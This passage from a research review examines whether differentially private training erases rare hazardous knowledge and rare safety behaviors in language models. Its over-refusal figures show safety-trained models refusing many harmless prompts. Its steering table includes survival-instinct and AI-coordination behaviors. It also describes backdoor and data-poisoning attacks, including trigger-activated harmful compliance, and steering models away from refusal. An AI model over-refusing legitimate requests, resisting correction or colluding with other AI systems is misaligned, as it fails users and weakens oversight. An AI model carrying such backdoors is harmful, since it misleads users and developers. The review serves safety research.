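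Larger models learn more from a single example, so noise could erase more of the hazardous examples that appear only once in a frontier model's training data. Even so, a developer should first check whether the model learns the rare hazard without noise. If it doesn't, adding noise loses useful knowledge and provides only a proof that the hazard was kept out.

A model that has lost a fact may also answer anyway. Lee and colleagues tested this with unlearning methods, which modify a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen information. One such method, RMU, cut a model's accuracy on open-ended hazardous questions from 42.7% to 8.4%. But the treated model refused almost none of the questions, and at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous content in 13.8% of its answers, down from 45.0% before treatment. Low accuracy on hazardous questions therefore doesn't guarantee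 that the answers are harmless. Noise might have a similar effect, because privately trained models state false claims confidently.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering selects documents by their meaning, which noise does not take into account. O'Brien and colleagues used the list of terms to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier decided which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data.

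On a biology test meant as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards.

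A milder filter at the AI company Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents that a classifier rated as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these hazards fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, but stricter settings mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

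Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier that best recognized harmful documents written for the test made the filter worse when they added it as a second check. A model trained with this filter scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained without any filter. This may be because real training documents differ too much from the artificial test documents.

Companies rarely publish such details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The quoted statement includes no measure of how well the filtering worked.

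Rathi and Radford made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. To test this safely, they tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving biology. Their classifier marked medical tokens, and training either ignored the model's errors on those tokens or ignored the errors and also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

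Noise could help most with the documents that even a good filter misses. If 2,000 sequences state a detail and a filter finds 99.5% of them, ten remain. At VaultGemma's settings, those ten would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.2, so the noise would reverse their combined push in about 42% of runs. The ratio for the full 2,000 would be about 42 under the same favorable assumptions. Filtering first could therefore make a common hazard rare enough for noise to work. The combination would still erase the model's harmless rare knowledge, so the developer would have to compare it with a stricter filter, which would mainly remove knowledge of nearby subjects.

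Filtering and noise are both better at keeping out facts than tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while such tendencies can emerge without it. Removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate in later tests. Noise should have even less effect than filtering on a tendency that many examples reinforce.

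Researchers disagree about whether a model must know a hazard to refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. Lee and colleagues found that models refused hazardous questions more selectively when they knew more of the hazardous answers. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 across 24 training runs.

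These results may be compatible. Telling medicine from other subjects is easier than telling dangerous virology from ordinary virology, and the second may require more knowledge. If so, a model that has lost rare hazardous knowledge could refuse too many legitimate questions about related topics.

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the knowledge in the model. They place a special token before hazardous text in training and teach the model to answer hazardous questions only after that token. Without the token, their main model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9% on hazardous questions, but only from 79.7% to 74.2% on ordinary ones. Training the model simply to refuse lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions to 47.9%. The developer must keep control of the model, because someone with a copy could insert the token.

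### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A developer can withhold documents on a subject and also use them to push the model away from it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, with medicine as a harmless test case. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that increased the model's error on some of the removed documents.

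They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives results for models with about one billion parameters. The last two columns show how much higher the error measure on test questions was than the unfiltered model's before this fine-tuning.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn | Medical questions | Biology questions |
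| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 |

DETER required more than 20 times as many tokens as filtering documents alone. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters, though the largest model used a gentler setting than the smaller ones, so the sizes are not perfectly comparable. DETER harmed knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to preserve, somewhat more than filtering did but less than the other two methods did.

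RMU raised the error on medical questions most before fine-tuning, but the model then relearned almost as quickly as it did after filtering alone. Testing only before fine-tuning would therefore have ranked the methods differently from testing how well they resist relearning. Likewise, a privately trained model's ignorance of a subject doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning could teach it that subject.

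2.09 million tokens is only about 15 to 20 books of text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, as intended, but no longer did worse than the token-filtered model. The advantage in the table is a delay in relearning medical knowledge, and the delay may be shorter for answering questions than for predicting medical papers.

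The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning for about 300 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million here. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, while the test here measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style.

### Unlearning rare and common facts

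Unlearning could remove a hazard that a developer discovers after training. Krishnan and colleagues tested how its success depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. They trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, with ten times as many texts about some people as about others. They then tried to make the models forget certain facts, such as a person's employer.

In the smallest model, frequency hardly affected accuracy on direct questions, which fell below 20% for both frequently and rarely mentioned people. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography to continue, it recovered about 20 percentage points more of the facts about the frequently mentioned people. Larger models kept even more knowledge that did not show up in their answers to direct questions.

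Krishnan and colleagues also found this pattern in OLMo-7B, using real facts and their counts in the model's training data. Facts in the common group appeared at least 100 times as often as those in the rare group. In a test on capital cities, the model forgot the rare facts faster and more completely, whether it had to produce the answer or judge whether a statement was true.

Unlearning and noise therefore both work best on rare knowledge. If a hazard is rare enough for noise to erase, a developer may be able to unlearn it instead, without losing every other rare fact. A hazard too common to unlearn is probably also too common for noise to erase. Noise has an advantage for hazards that nobody has identified, because unlearning requires a list of what to remove.

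Unlearning also did some harm to other knowledge. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions about untargeted people fell by about 25%, and the ability to complete their biographies fell by about 10%.

### Planted examples as a test of noise

Security researchers have tested DP-SGD as a filter for harmful training examples. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples that change what a model learns. A common type creates a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker usually controls few examples, so the defender hopes that clipping and noise will suppress their influence.

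*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and that the two point in different directions. Clipping caps the length of each gradient, so it should weaken poisoned examples more than clean ones. In an attack that used a single poisoned record against a model of shopping habits, clipping reduced the success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. In a test on clothing images, combining clipping and noise reduced the success rate to zero.

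When the attacker could add several records to the shopping data, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping bound, although the average number of records it needed rose from about 1 to 5. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. Hazardous facts pose the same problem on a larger scale, because noise strong enough to keep a model from learning a fact that appears several times also damages much of what the developer wants to keep.

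Hong and colleagues also took a model trained with DP-SGD and retrained it without privacy on data that contained poisoned records. Attacks with a single poisoned record then succeeded 16.7% of the time instead of 46.6%. Attacks with several records still succeeded every time, but needed about 3.5 records on average instead of 1.8. Private training therefore offered some resistance to harmful examples added later, but a few more of them overcame it.

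Clipping provided most of the protection in the single-record attacks, but that protection can be misleading. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained hundreds of models with and without planted examples, checked how reliably they could tell the two groups apart, and computed the smallest ε consistent with the results. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, yet a standard backdoor gave a value of at most 0.11 under clipping alone, which looks like very strong privacy.

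They then designed planted examples that push the model in a direction where ordinary examples vary little, and these remained easy to detect after clipping. In one setup without noise, they could tell the two groups apart perfectly, which gave a value of 4.54, the highest their test could produce. With enough noise to guarantee an ε of 1, the measured value never exceeded 0.17 in the same series of tests.

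For some settings with the same guaranteed ε, Jagielski and colleagues measured very different values of ε depending on the clipping bound. A hazardous document that wasn't written to survive clipping may be as easy to suppress as the standard backdoor. But a developer can't assume this for text that an attacker has planted, and success in suppressing ordinary documents is weak evidence that planted text would be suppressed too.

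Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found that DP-SGD can work well against backdoor attacks. They took an image model pretrained on public photographs and trained its final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker added a small patch to some images of one class and labeled them as another. With a tenth of the class poisoned, DP-SGD at an ε of 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%. Accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for the undefended model.

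A tenth of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, far more than the group guarantee covers at that ε. But the test favored the defender, because the model already had useful visual knowledge and also trained on thousands of clean, correctly labeled images of the same class. The accuracy figure also covers only ten common classes, so it doesn't show whether the model lost rare but harmless knowledge.

The protection weakened as the share of poisoned images grew, and it depended on the optimizer and the clipping bound. Razmi and colleagues think these settings explain why earlier studies disagreed about DP-SGD as a defense. In one case, a low learning rate with heavy noise and strict clipping seemed to preserve the backdoor better than expected. They suspect that the model could barely learn the normal images but still learned the simple, repeated patch, which would mean that noise doesn't always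 remove harmful behavior before useful abilities.

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, in which many separate models vote on each answer. When the system discarded answers without a large enough majority, it resisted the backdoor best with no noise. Much of its protection came from splitting the data among the models, which left each with only a few poisoned images.

### Why 250 poisoned documents matter

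Later work on language models shows that an attacker may need only a few hundred documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100 such documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

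For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. So a developer can't assume that a fixed number of harmful documents will become harmless in a larger dataset.

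Souly and colleagues trained their models without DP noise, so their result doesn't show how many documents would be enough against DP-SGD. The group privacy rule is little help, because at an ε of 2 it allows 250 records to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^500. For an outcome that starts at 0.1%, the rule would give a limit below 100% only if ε were below about 0.028, even if δ were zero.

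The comparison is worse for VaultGemma because its guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span at least two sequences. With about 500 affected sequences, ε would have to be below roughly 0.014, less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's.

The estimated signal-to-noise ratio for 500 sequences is about 10 if their gradients point entirely toward the backdoor, and about 1 if only a tenth of each gradient does, so the attack could plausibly succeed or fail. A fixed trigger followed by gibberish is probably easier to learn than a fact that 200 articles express in different ways, so the heavy loss of such facts doesn't show that the attack would fail.

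With noise, the number of documents needed to teach a lesson may also stop being constant as the training data grows. Suppose a developer trains on 20 times as much data but keeps the batch size, noise multiplier and number of passes the same. Each document still enters the same number of batches, but the run has 20 times as many steps, so the accumulated noise grows by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A lesson would then need about 4.5 times as many documents to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. If the developer instead made the batches 20 times as large and kept the number of steps the same, the required number of documents would not change.

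This would help against an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of documents. It would help less against hazardous details that occur naturally, because a dataset 20 times as large will usually also contain more papers, summaries and reposts that state them.

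## Deciding whether rare safety behaviors will survive

A developer who wants noise to erase rare hazards also needs to know which rare safety behaviors it would erase. No study appears to have tested this directly. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026), whose title suggests such a test, adds no noise and instead varies how many training examples teach a model to protect personal information.

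Whether a rare safety behavior survives depends on whether the response needs a shared pattern, an exception or a rare fact, and on which stage of training uses the noise. Studies of how ordinary models learn to refuse and tests of private training methods on average behavior give some indirect evidence about survival.

### Noise in pretraining and noise in safety training

Pretraining on a large amount of text gives a language model most of its knowledge. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests and to refuse dangerous ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that models almost never refused harmful requests before instruction tuning but did so reliably afterwards.

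Noise used only in pretraining, as in VaultGemma, can erase facts that the model will later need to recognize a danger or give correct advice, but it can't erase refusals the model hasn't learned yet. If only instruction tuning uses noise, the model should keep most of what it learned in pretraining but may fail to learn from rare examples in the safety data.

A developer might also add noise later, for example when privately fine-tuning a finished chatbot on a hospital's records. The model has already learned to refuse by then, but fine-tuning can weaken its refusals even without noise. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning two safety-trained models on harmless school mathematics problems, with no privacy noise, substantially weakened their refusals. If refusals weaken after private fine-tuning, the developer needs a second model, fine-tuned on the same data without noise, to find out whether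 the noise is responsible.

### Refusal as a shared pattern

Refusal is the safety behavior with the best evidence for a shared pattern. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal depends on one direction in these activations, found by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes how researchers push a model's activations along this direction to make it refuse more, or the opposite way to make it comply more.

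If refusing to help with counterfeit money and refusing to help with explosives both depend on this direction, examples of either should reinforce both. *How I Aligned Your Model* used 91,642 refusals in training. Suppose each one pushed the model toward refusing some rare dangerous request 1% as strongly as an example of refusing that exact request would. Together they would have the effect of about 916 such examples, so losing the three examples of the rare request to noise would hardly matter.

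In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) measured how far refusals carry over to new topics. They used preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to each prompt and raises the probability of the better one. The training requests covered six broad topics, such as cybercrime and hate. The test requests covered three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. Both sets used tricks to get past a model's refusals, but the tricks were different in each set.

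Training reduced the success rate of these attacks by 10% to 30%, and for three of the four models most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 examples. The researchers also trained models on one, two, four or six topics. Adding topics helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse requests on a topic that its latest safety data doesn't cover.

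The training and test topics overlapped somewhat, because the training set included bioterrorism and the test set included bioweapons. All four models had also already had safety training, so the new examples may mainly have strengthened existing behavior. Even a very small number of examples can do that. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding 50 or 100 well-chosen safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning data made several models less harmful than adding the same number of random ones, and that plain refusals worked especially well.

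None of these experiments used noise, and none can show what happens to the rarest topics. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues labeled 27 narrow topics but merged them into nine because some were too small to analyze. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) took its safety examples only from the three most common of 14 harm categories. Rare dangers can therefore be missing from safety data before training adds noise.

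### Recognizing that a request is dangerous

A general habit of refusing helps only if the model detects the danger. Nguyen and colleagues review research finding that models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that they detect harm in different layers from the ones that produce refusals. A privately trained model could therefore keep the ability to refuse but still comply with a request because it no longer detects the danger.

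Training noise probably won't stop a model from recognizing obvious dangers. A request for help with a bomb resembles thousands of other requests about weapons and violence. But a request to combine two household products may look like an ordinary cleaning question unless the model knows that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. If only a few training documents mention that reaction, recognizing the danger depends on a rare fact.

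The second stage of preference training in *How I Aligned Your Model* shows how few examples may remain for the difficult cases. Each training pair required a safe answer and a harmful one from the developers' fine-tuned model. The model never complied with most of the harmful prompts, so the developers collected only 1,758 pairs. The first stage had already taught the model to refuse most harmful requests, and the second had to correct the remaining failures with about a fiftieth as many examples. Noise in the second stage would probably damage these corrections more than the model's general habit of refusing.

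### When an exception gives way to the common response

A model that loses an exception usually falls back on its response to similar prompts. If that response is to help, the model helps when it should refuse or warn. For example, a model that had learned to recommend honey when a child swallows a battery, but lost the warning against giving honey to infants, would tell the parent of a ten-month-old how much to give.

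If refusal is the common response, the error is instead to refuse legitimate requests. Suppose a nurse checking a prescription asks what dose of a drug would be fatal. Most training examples that mention fatal doses may teach refusal, and only a few may show a legitimate medical question. A model that failed to learn from those few would refuse the nurse too.

Noise could make the same model too permissive on some subjects and too cautious on others, while its overall refusal rate stayed about the same.

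Ordinary safety training already causes the second error. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Before safety training | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
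| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The data for plain fine-tuning contained 16,000 harmless prompts and only 4,000 from a safety dataset, so most examples trained the models to help. But the harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so probably few of them looked dangerous. The models seem to have learned to refuse alarming wording without learning enough about when it is innocent.

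Adding more refusals to the training data can make this worse. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that one large Llama model refused more than 20% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after training on nearly 4,000 examples. A smaller Llama model refused 35% after 50,000 examples, and 70% on a harder set of such requests. A large Qwen model hardly changed even after 100,000. Depending on the model, a developer who adds thousands of refusals to outweigh the noise could damage the exceptions.

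Private training should make a model more likely to give the common response, because clipping and noise weaken the late updates that let a few exceptions override that response in ordinary training. This is an inference, but it fits the large drops in accuracy on the rare "8" in the digit experiments.

The result for Gemma with written reasoning suggests that the loss is not inevitable. Its training examples explained why each request was safe or harmful, and it refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts. In one test, attacks on it succeeded 7.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% after plain fine-tuning. An explanation may support an exception better than an answer alone would, by connecting it to knowledge the model already has. The same method worked much less well for Llama, and nobody has tried it with noise.

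### Responses that need a rare fact

The evidence for loss is strongest here, because private training lost most of the invented facts that appeared in about 200 articles each. A honey dose that appears in three documents has little chance of surviving the same training.

The outcome again depends on which stage of training is private. Private fine-tuning on other data would probably not erase the dose if the model learned it in ordinary pretraining. If pretraining was private, ordinary safety training could still teach the dose, but only if someone thought to include it.

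A model that lacks the fact may still respond in the style of its safety training. It could express concern, tell the parents to go to a hospital, and then state a wrong dose. A test that checks only for concern and the hospital advice would pass this answer.

### Private steering of seven behaviors

In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a private method called steering on behaviors that matter for safety. Steering differs a good deal from DP-SGD and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It uses questions with two possible answers, one that shows a behavior and one that doesn't. It runs each question through the model with each answer and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then limits the length of each difference to 1, averages the differences, and adds Gaussian noise to the average. The resulting vector is added to the model's activations for every token of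 every prompt.

The table shows the results for the seven behaviors with a Llama 2 model. GPT-4 rated open-ended answers out of 10. Steering pushed the model toward each behavior, including unwanted ones such as false claims, so a higher score doesn't always mean a safer model.

| Behavior | Examples | Total ε | No steering | Steering without noise | Private steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
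| Agreeing with the user over the truth | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| Making false claims | 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.94 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 950 | 2.1 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 3.56 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 2.3 | 6.12 | 6.50 | 5.92 |
| Refusal | 408 | 4.7 | 7.86 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Coordinating with other AI systems | 360 | 5.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Accepting correction | 290 | 6.6 | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.42 |

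For refusal, steering without noise raised the score by 0.12 and private steering raised it by 0.02. These differences are too small to tell whether noise removed most of the effect or all three scores are practically the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness scores can vary even among models fine-tuned in the same way, which is another reason not to rely on differences of this size.

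The other behaviors show no consistent pattern. Private steering had a larger effect than ordinary steering on short-term rewards and accepting correction, but it moved survival instinct in the wrong direction. On multiple-choice questions, private steering did about as well as ordinary steering. It consistently did better than no steering for three of the four model families.

Goel and colleagues did not split these results by how rare a situation was among the examples. The method adds the same vector to every prompt, so it can't easily handle exceptions. If a few examples call for the opposite response, they only make the average vector slightly shorter, so steering would lose them even without noise.

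A pattern that many examples share can be large enough to survive the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.02 along any one direction. If the differences for all 408 refusal examples had length 1 and pointed the same way, their average would be 50 times that standard deviation. Three examples with a direction of their own would contribute only 3/408 to the average, or about 0.007, which is roughly a third of the standard deviation. About eight such examples would be needed to match it.

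In a privacy test, Goel and colleagues planted invented text about a fictional place in the steering examples. Their attack tried to tell from the model's output which of two versions they had planted. Noise made the planted text harder to detect. With a Qwen model, the attack missed 0.5% of the planted texts without noise and 50% with it. With Llama 2, the misses rose from 1.8% to 19%.

This result is not a reliable measurement for a text that appears in only one example. For Llama 2, the attack detected 81% of the planted texts with a 10% false alarm rate. If the text had appeared in only one of 1,000 examples, the noise should have limited detection to about 15% at that false alarm rate. The planted text may have appeared in several examples. The results are also inconsistent, because those error rates imply an ε of about 2.1 and the paper reports 0.6.

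### Private preference training and its averages

Preference training is closer to how companies shape a model's behavior, and several groups have made it private. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) uses a common version in which a reward model learns from people's choices to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The paper makes every stage private, including the reward model, because each later update depends on its scores.

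This arrangement could weaken a rare safety preference. If the reward model fails to learn the preference, it may give the wrong answer a high score, and the next stage will reinforce that answer. Wu and colleagues did not test this. They reported average scores for writing positive film reviews and summarizing posts.

Gao and Yang (*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2026) and Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, 2026) used data more relevant to safety. Both trained models with DP-SGD on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human choices between answers meant to be helpful and harmless. Gao and Yang also used conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. The film reviews in the table are from Wu and colleagues, the two win rates from Gao and Yang, and the last row from Jiang and colleagues. A win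 means GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the one people had chosen.

| Task and model | Measure | Before | With privacy | Without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 Large | Average reward | −0.24 | 3.20 (ε = 4) | 3.32 |
| Anthropic-HH, Pythia 2.8B | Wins | 12.1% | 37.0% (ε = 2) | 38.7% |
| OpenAssistant, Llama 3 8B | Wins | 16.2% | 45.8% (ε = 4) | 59.1% |
| Anthropic-HH, Qwen 2.5 3B | Answer pairs ranked correctly | 50% (chance) | 55% (ε = 16) | 64% |

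Private training kept about 94% of the improvement in the second row and 69% in the third. Jiang and colleagues got a much worse result, despite a weaker privacy guarantee. Their model achieved only about 7% of the improvement in the training objective that ordinary training produced, and changing the clipping bound did not clearly help.

The two groups measured different things. Gao and Yang started from a model that had not learned to hold a conversation, and most of its improvement came from imitating good answers before it learned from the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues started from a model that could already converse and measured only how it ranked pairs. They also used batches of 64, which is small for private training. Neither result reliably predicts what would happen with a different model, even on average.

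*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable averages. Its best method gave a Llama model a score of 1.88 at an ε of 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy. But the score at an ε of 1 was lower than at an ε of 0, where a private method can learn nothing. The algorithm also clips the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, so the results are a poor guide to what standard DP-SGD would do. The score was an average over 300 prompts covering general knowledge, reasoning, summaries and creative writing.

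Averages like these could hide the complete loss of a rare safety behavior. If the behavior accounts for one comparison in a thousand, losing it lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' tests varied by about one point between repeated runs.

Private methods can also discard rare preferences before training. Gao and Yang's method sorts human choices into a few clusters, privately trains a reward model for each cluster, and uses the reward models to create artificial training data. It improved average win rates in most of their comparisons, but it drops clusters with too few examples because the smallest cluster determines the privacy guarantee. A rare safety preference would either be dropped with its cluster or be grouped with more common preferences.

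### What happens to lessons from individual comparisons

Jiang and colleagues also developed PrivDPO, which treats the prompt and both answers as public and protects only the record of which answer a person preferred. It multiplies each comparison's effect on training by a random factor that averages 1, instead of clipping gradients and adding noise to every parameter. These random factors mostly average out over thousands of similar comparisons, but they may not when there are only three.

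The risk is easier to calculate for randomized response, a simpler method. At an ε of 1, it reverses each recorded preference with a probability of about 27%. If only three comparisons show the right response to a rare danger, there is about an 18% chance that at least two are reversed, so that most of them teach the model the wrong response. With a thousand comparisons, a reversed majority is practically impossible.

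Jiang and colleagues measured how much a model learns about particular comparisons. They used the model to guess people's choices and measured how much training improved the guesses. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary preference training improved them by 9.76 percentage points more for comparisons in the training data than for new ones. With PrivDPO, this difference was 0.01 points at an ε of 0.5 and stayed near zero at an ε of 1. At that setting, a Qwen model ranked 63.6% of new pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% without privacy.

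This is the clearest evidence that private preference training can preserve general preferences while removing almost everything specific to individual examples. It doesn't show how much of the removed information was useful. Some of it probably reflected individual annotators' accidental choices, and some may have reflected correct responses to unusual situations.

PrivDPO has a further risk for rare dangers. Before the preference stage, it trains the model equally on the preferred and rejected answers, so that this step doesn't reveal which answers people preferred. For a dangerous request, the rejected answer may be the harmful one. In that case, the preference stage has to teach the model to avoid an answer it was just trained to give. If the random factors keep the model from learning this, it could end up less safe than if the developer had left the example out. Jiang and colleagues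 did not test this.

### Social bias as a comparison

Research on stereotypes shows how much the apparent effect of private training can depend on the test. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma with two ordinary Gemma models in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* One test used pairs of similar sentences, one of which contained a stereotype. VaultGemma assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 58.0% of pairs, compared with 63.0% for Gemma 3 1B and 64.3% for Gemma 2 2B. A model with no preference would score 50%.

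VaultGemma also did better on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. Its preference for the stereotypical reading was 50.3%, compared with 58.8% and 62.1% for the other two models. When the grammar settled the meaning, all three models scored about 62%.

The advantage did not appear consistently in other tests. When the models completed texts about different groups, VaultGemma treated the groups more equally on some measures and less equally on others. On multiple-choice questions and predictions from personal records, the models often scored close to chance, so those tests showed little about bias.

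Tenorio and colleagues suggest that noise weakens the frequent associations behind stereotypes. This is a little surprising, since noise usually harms rare lessons more than frequent ones. Another possible explanation is that VaultGemma learned less about the world. In one test, the models that were better at telling sensible sentences from irrelevant ones also preferred stereotypes more. VaultGemma scored lowest on both measures, so an apparent gain in safety could be a side effect of lower ability.

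A 2024 study by Srivastava and others, cited by Tenorio and colleagues, found that private fine-tuning can amplify stereotypes because examples that contradict them have less influence. Those examples are exceptions to a common pattern, so the finding supports the concern that private training makes models fall back on the common response.

### The case for survival

Rare safety behaviors are most likely to survive if a model learns its facts and refusals without noise, and the developer uses private training only to adapt it to new data. The model has then already learned the rare examples, so clipping and noise mainly limit what it learns from the new data. In the tests with Wikipedia articles, private fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce accuracy on older topics. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal, but a small number of well-chosen safety examples can counteract this.

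There is also good reason to expect a rare safety behavior to survive when the safety training itself is private, as long as the rare danger resembles common ones. A model may refuse requests for an unusual weapon without training on any examples of them, if it classifies them as requests for a weapon. In experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, refusals carried over to new topics. When hundreds of examples teach the same behavior, their combined signal can be far stronger than the noise. Counting only the examples that mention the rare danger would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk of losing the behavior.

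### The case for loss

A rare safety behavior is much less likely to survive if the noise is present when the model first learns it and the data contains nothing similar. The clearest case is advice that depends on an exact dose. A refusal can be just as vulnerable if the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know an obscure fact, because learning to refuse thousands of other dangerous requests won't help the model recognize this one.

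When a safety behavior is an exception to the usual response, losing it can be worse than having no relevant training, because the model may confidently give the usual response where it is wrong. Private training reduced the traces of individual comparisons almost to zero but left average preferences close to normal, so a developer could easily overlook the loss of a rare behavior. For example, a model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still tell the parent of a ten-month-old to give honey, which is unsafe before age one.

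## Protecting rare safety examples during private training

The most reliable way to protect a rare safety behavior is to train without noise on the examples that teach it. Many of these examples contain nothing private. The advice not to give honey to infants comes from published medical guidance, and a company's staff can write refusals specifically for training. Other examples, such as real conversations with people in crisis, need privacy. For those, a developer can add more examples of the same lesson or change how the algorithm samples and clips them.

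### Training on public examples without noise

Suppose a hospital privately fine-tunes a chatbot on patient records, then trains it without clipping or noise on 5,000 safety dialogues written by its staff. The second round of training does not weaken the privacy guarantee for the patient records, because further computation on the output of a private procedure cannot weaken its guarantee as long as the computation does not use the private data again. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) also rely on this rule, called post-processing, in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*.

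The chance that safety training gives the final chatbot a particular property, such as repeating a certain patient's diagnosis, depends only on the privately trained model and the staff's dialogues. The patient's record can affect the result only by changing which privately trained model the hospital starts from. ε and δ already limit that effect, so the same limit applies to the final chatbot.

Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2024), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation*, built a three-stage method on this rule. They trained a language model on synthetic text, fine-tuned it privately at an ε of 8 to summarize or paraphrase, and then trained it without noise on its own filtered output. GPT-4 preferred its outputs to those of ordinary private fine-tuning in 78% of comparisons, and the final model made 84% fewer language errors. A later stage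 can evidently repair widespread damage to a model's writing, but these tests did not cover safety.

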